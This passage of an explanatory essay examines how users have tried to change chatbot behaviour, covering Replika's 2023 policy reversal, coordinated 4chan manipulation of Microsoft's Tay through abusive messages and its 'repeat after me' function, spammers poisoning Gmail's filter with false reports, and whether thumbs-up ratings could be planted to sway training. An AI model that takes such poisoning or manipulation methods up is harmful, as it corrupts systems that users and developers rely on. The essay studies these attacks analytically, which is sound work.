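OpenAI retired GPT-4o two weeks before the Pentagon deal, which makes the March reviews harder to interpret. Some of the people who cancelled ChatGPT or gave it one star that weekend may already have been angry about GPT-4o. Sensor Tower's totals don't separate them from people reacting to the deal.

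### Replika in 2023

Replika, an app made by the company Luka, offers a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner. In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. At about the same time, Luka blocked erotic role-play, which many subscribers had paid for, and the chatbots began refusing it or changing the subject.

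Users who gathered on Replika's Reddit forum wanted the old behaviour back or a refund. Some described the change as losing a partner, and the moderators posted links to suicide-prevention services. In late March Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's founder, announced that users who had joined before 1 February could go back to the earlier version, but newer users could not.

Luka and OpenAI thus chose almost the same compromise. Each gave the old behaviour back to existing customers who were threatening to leave and withheld it from others. That is an easy way to end a protest, since newcomers don't miss what they never had. It also makes it hard to attribute the reversals to the number of complaints rather than the threat of lost subscriptions. Luka was a small company that depended on the people it had angered, so it might have reversed the change because of cancellations even if nobody had complained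 on its forum.

In both disputes, people were trying to influence how a model talked, which is supposedly what feedback buttons are for, but they succeeded by petitioning the company in public. A thumbs-down on a GPT-5 answer could at most have slightly influenced a later version of GPT-5, not brought back a model that OpenAI had switched off.

### Tay, the chatbot that repeated its attackers

Organized users changed what a chatbot said as early as 2016. On 23 March, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a teenage girl, on Twitter and said it would get smarter as people talked to it. Users of the forum 4chan, among others, encouraged one another to send it racist and misogynistic messages. Tay was soon praising Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours after the launch. The company apologized and blamed a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability.

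Much of what Tay posted needed no training, although people often cite it as proof that a crowd can retrain a chatbot. Users dictated some of its worst messages through its "repeat after me" function. Tay also produced offensive replies that no one had dictated. Microsoft did not publish enough about the system to show how much these replies came from learning within that one day, from its original data, or from the conversation it was having at the time.

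Unlike a chatbot's raters, the attackers could also write the words they wanted Tay to use and see on Twitter within seconds whether each attempt had worked. That must have made the attack more entertaining and easier to improve.

### Has anyone organized thumbs ratings?

There is no well-known case of users organizing thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, or any other feedback used in training, to change how a chatbot behaves. News reports on the March wave and on QuitGPT describe reviews, uninstalls, cancellations and pledges, and Tay's attackers used ordinary messages.

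Spammers have tried something similar on another kind of AI system, Gmail's spam filter, which learned from users' reports. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in 2018 that they regularly tried to mislead the filter by reporting large amounts of spam as legitimate mail. He counted at least four large attempts within a few months. The spammers had a strong financial motive and could check whether the false reports had worked by sending more spam. Outsiders know about the attempts only because someone at Google chose to mention them.

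A chatbot company might also discard planted thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings in routine filtering without recognizing them as a campaign. If it did recognize the campaign, it would have reasons to keep quiet, since an announcement could embarrass it and invite imitators. OpenAI does disclose some misuse. According to TechSpot, it reported in June 2026 that Chinese users had tried to use ChatGPT to turn Americans against data centres. But those users were trying to influence the public, and OpenAI could report them without admitting that anyone could tamper with its models.

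The lack of public reports does little to rule out attempts to plant ratings. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten groups had tried, that a company had a 30% chance of noticing each attempt, and that it would disclose one in ten of those it noticed. Each attempt would have a 3% chance of becoming public, and the chance that outsiders had heard of none would be 0.97^10, or about 74%.

The lack of reports is stronger evidence against large campaigns than small ones. Thousands of strangers can't coordinate their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings unless somebody asks them to, and the request would probably appear on a forum where reporters and company staff could read it, as the calls to cancel ChatGPT did. So a mass campaign of this kind, at least a successful one, has probably not happened yet. A few people with several accounts and a private chat would need no public appeal, so the lack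 of reports is hardly any evidence against small campaigns.
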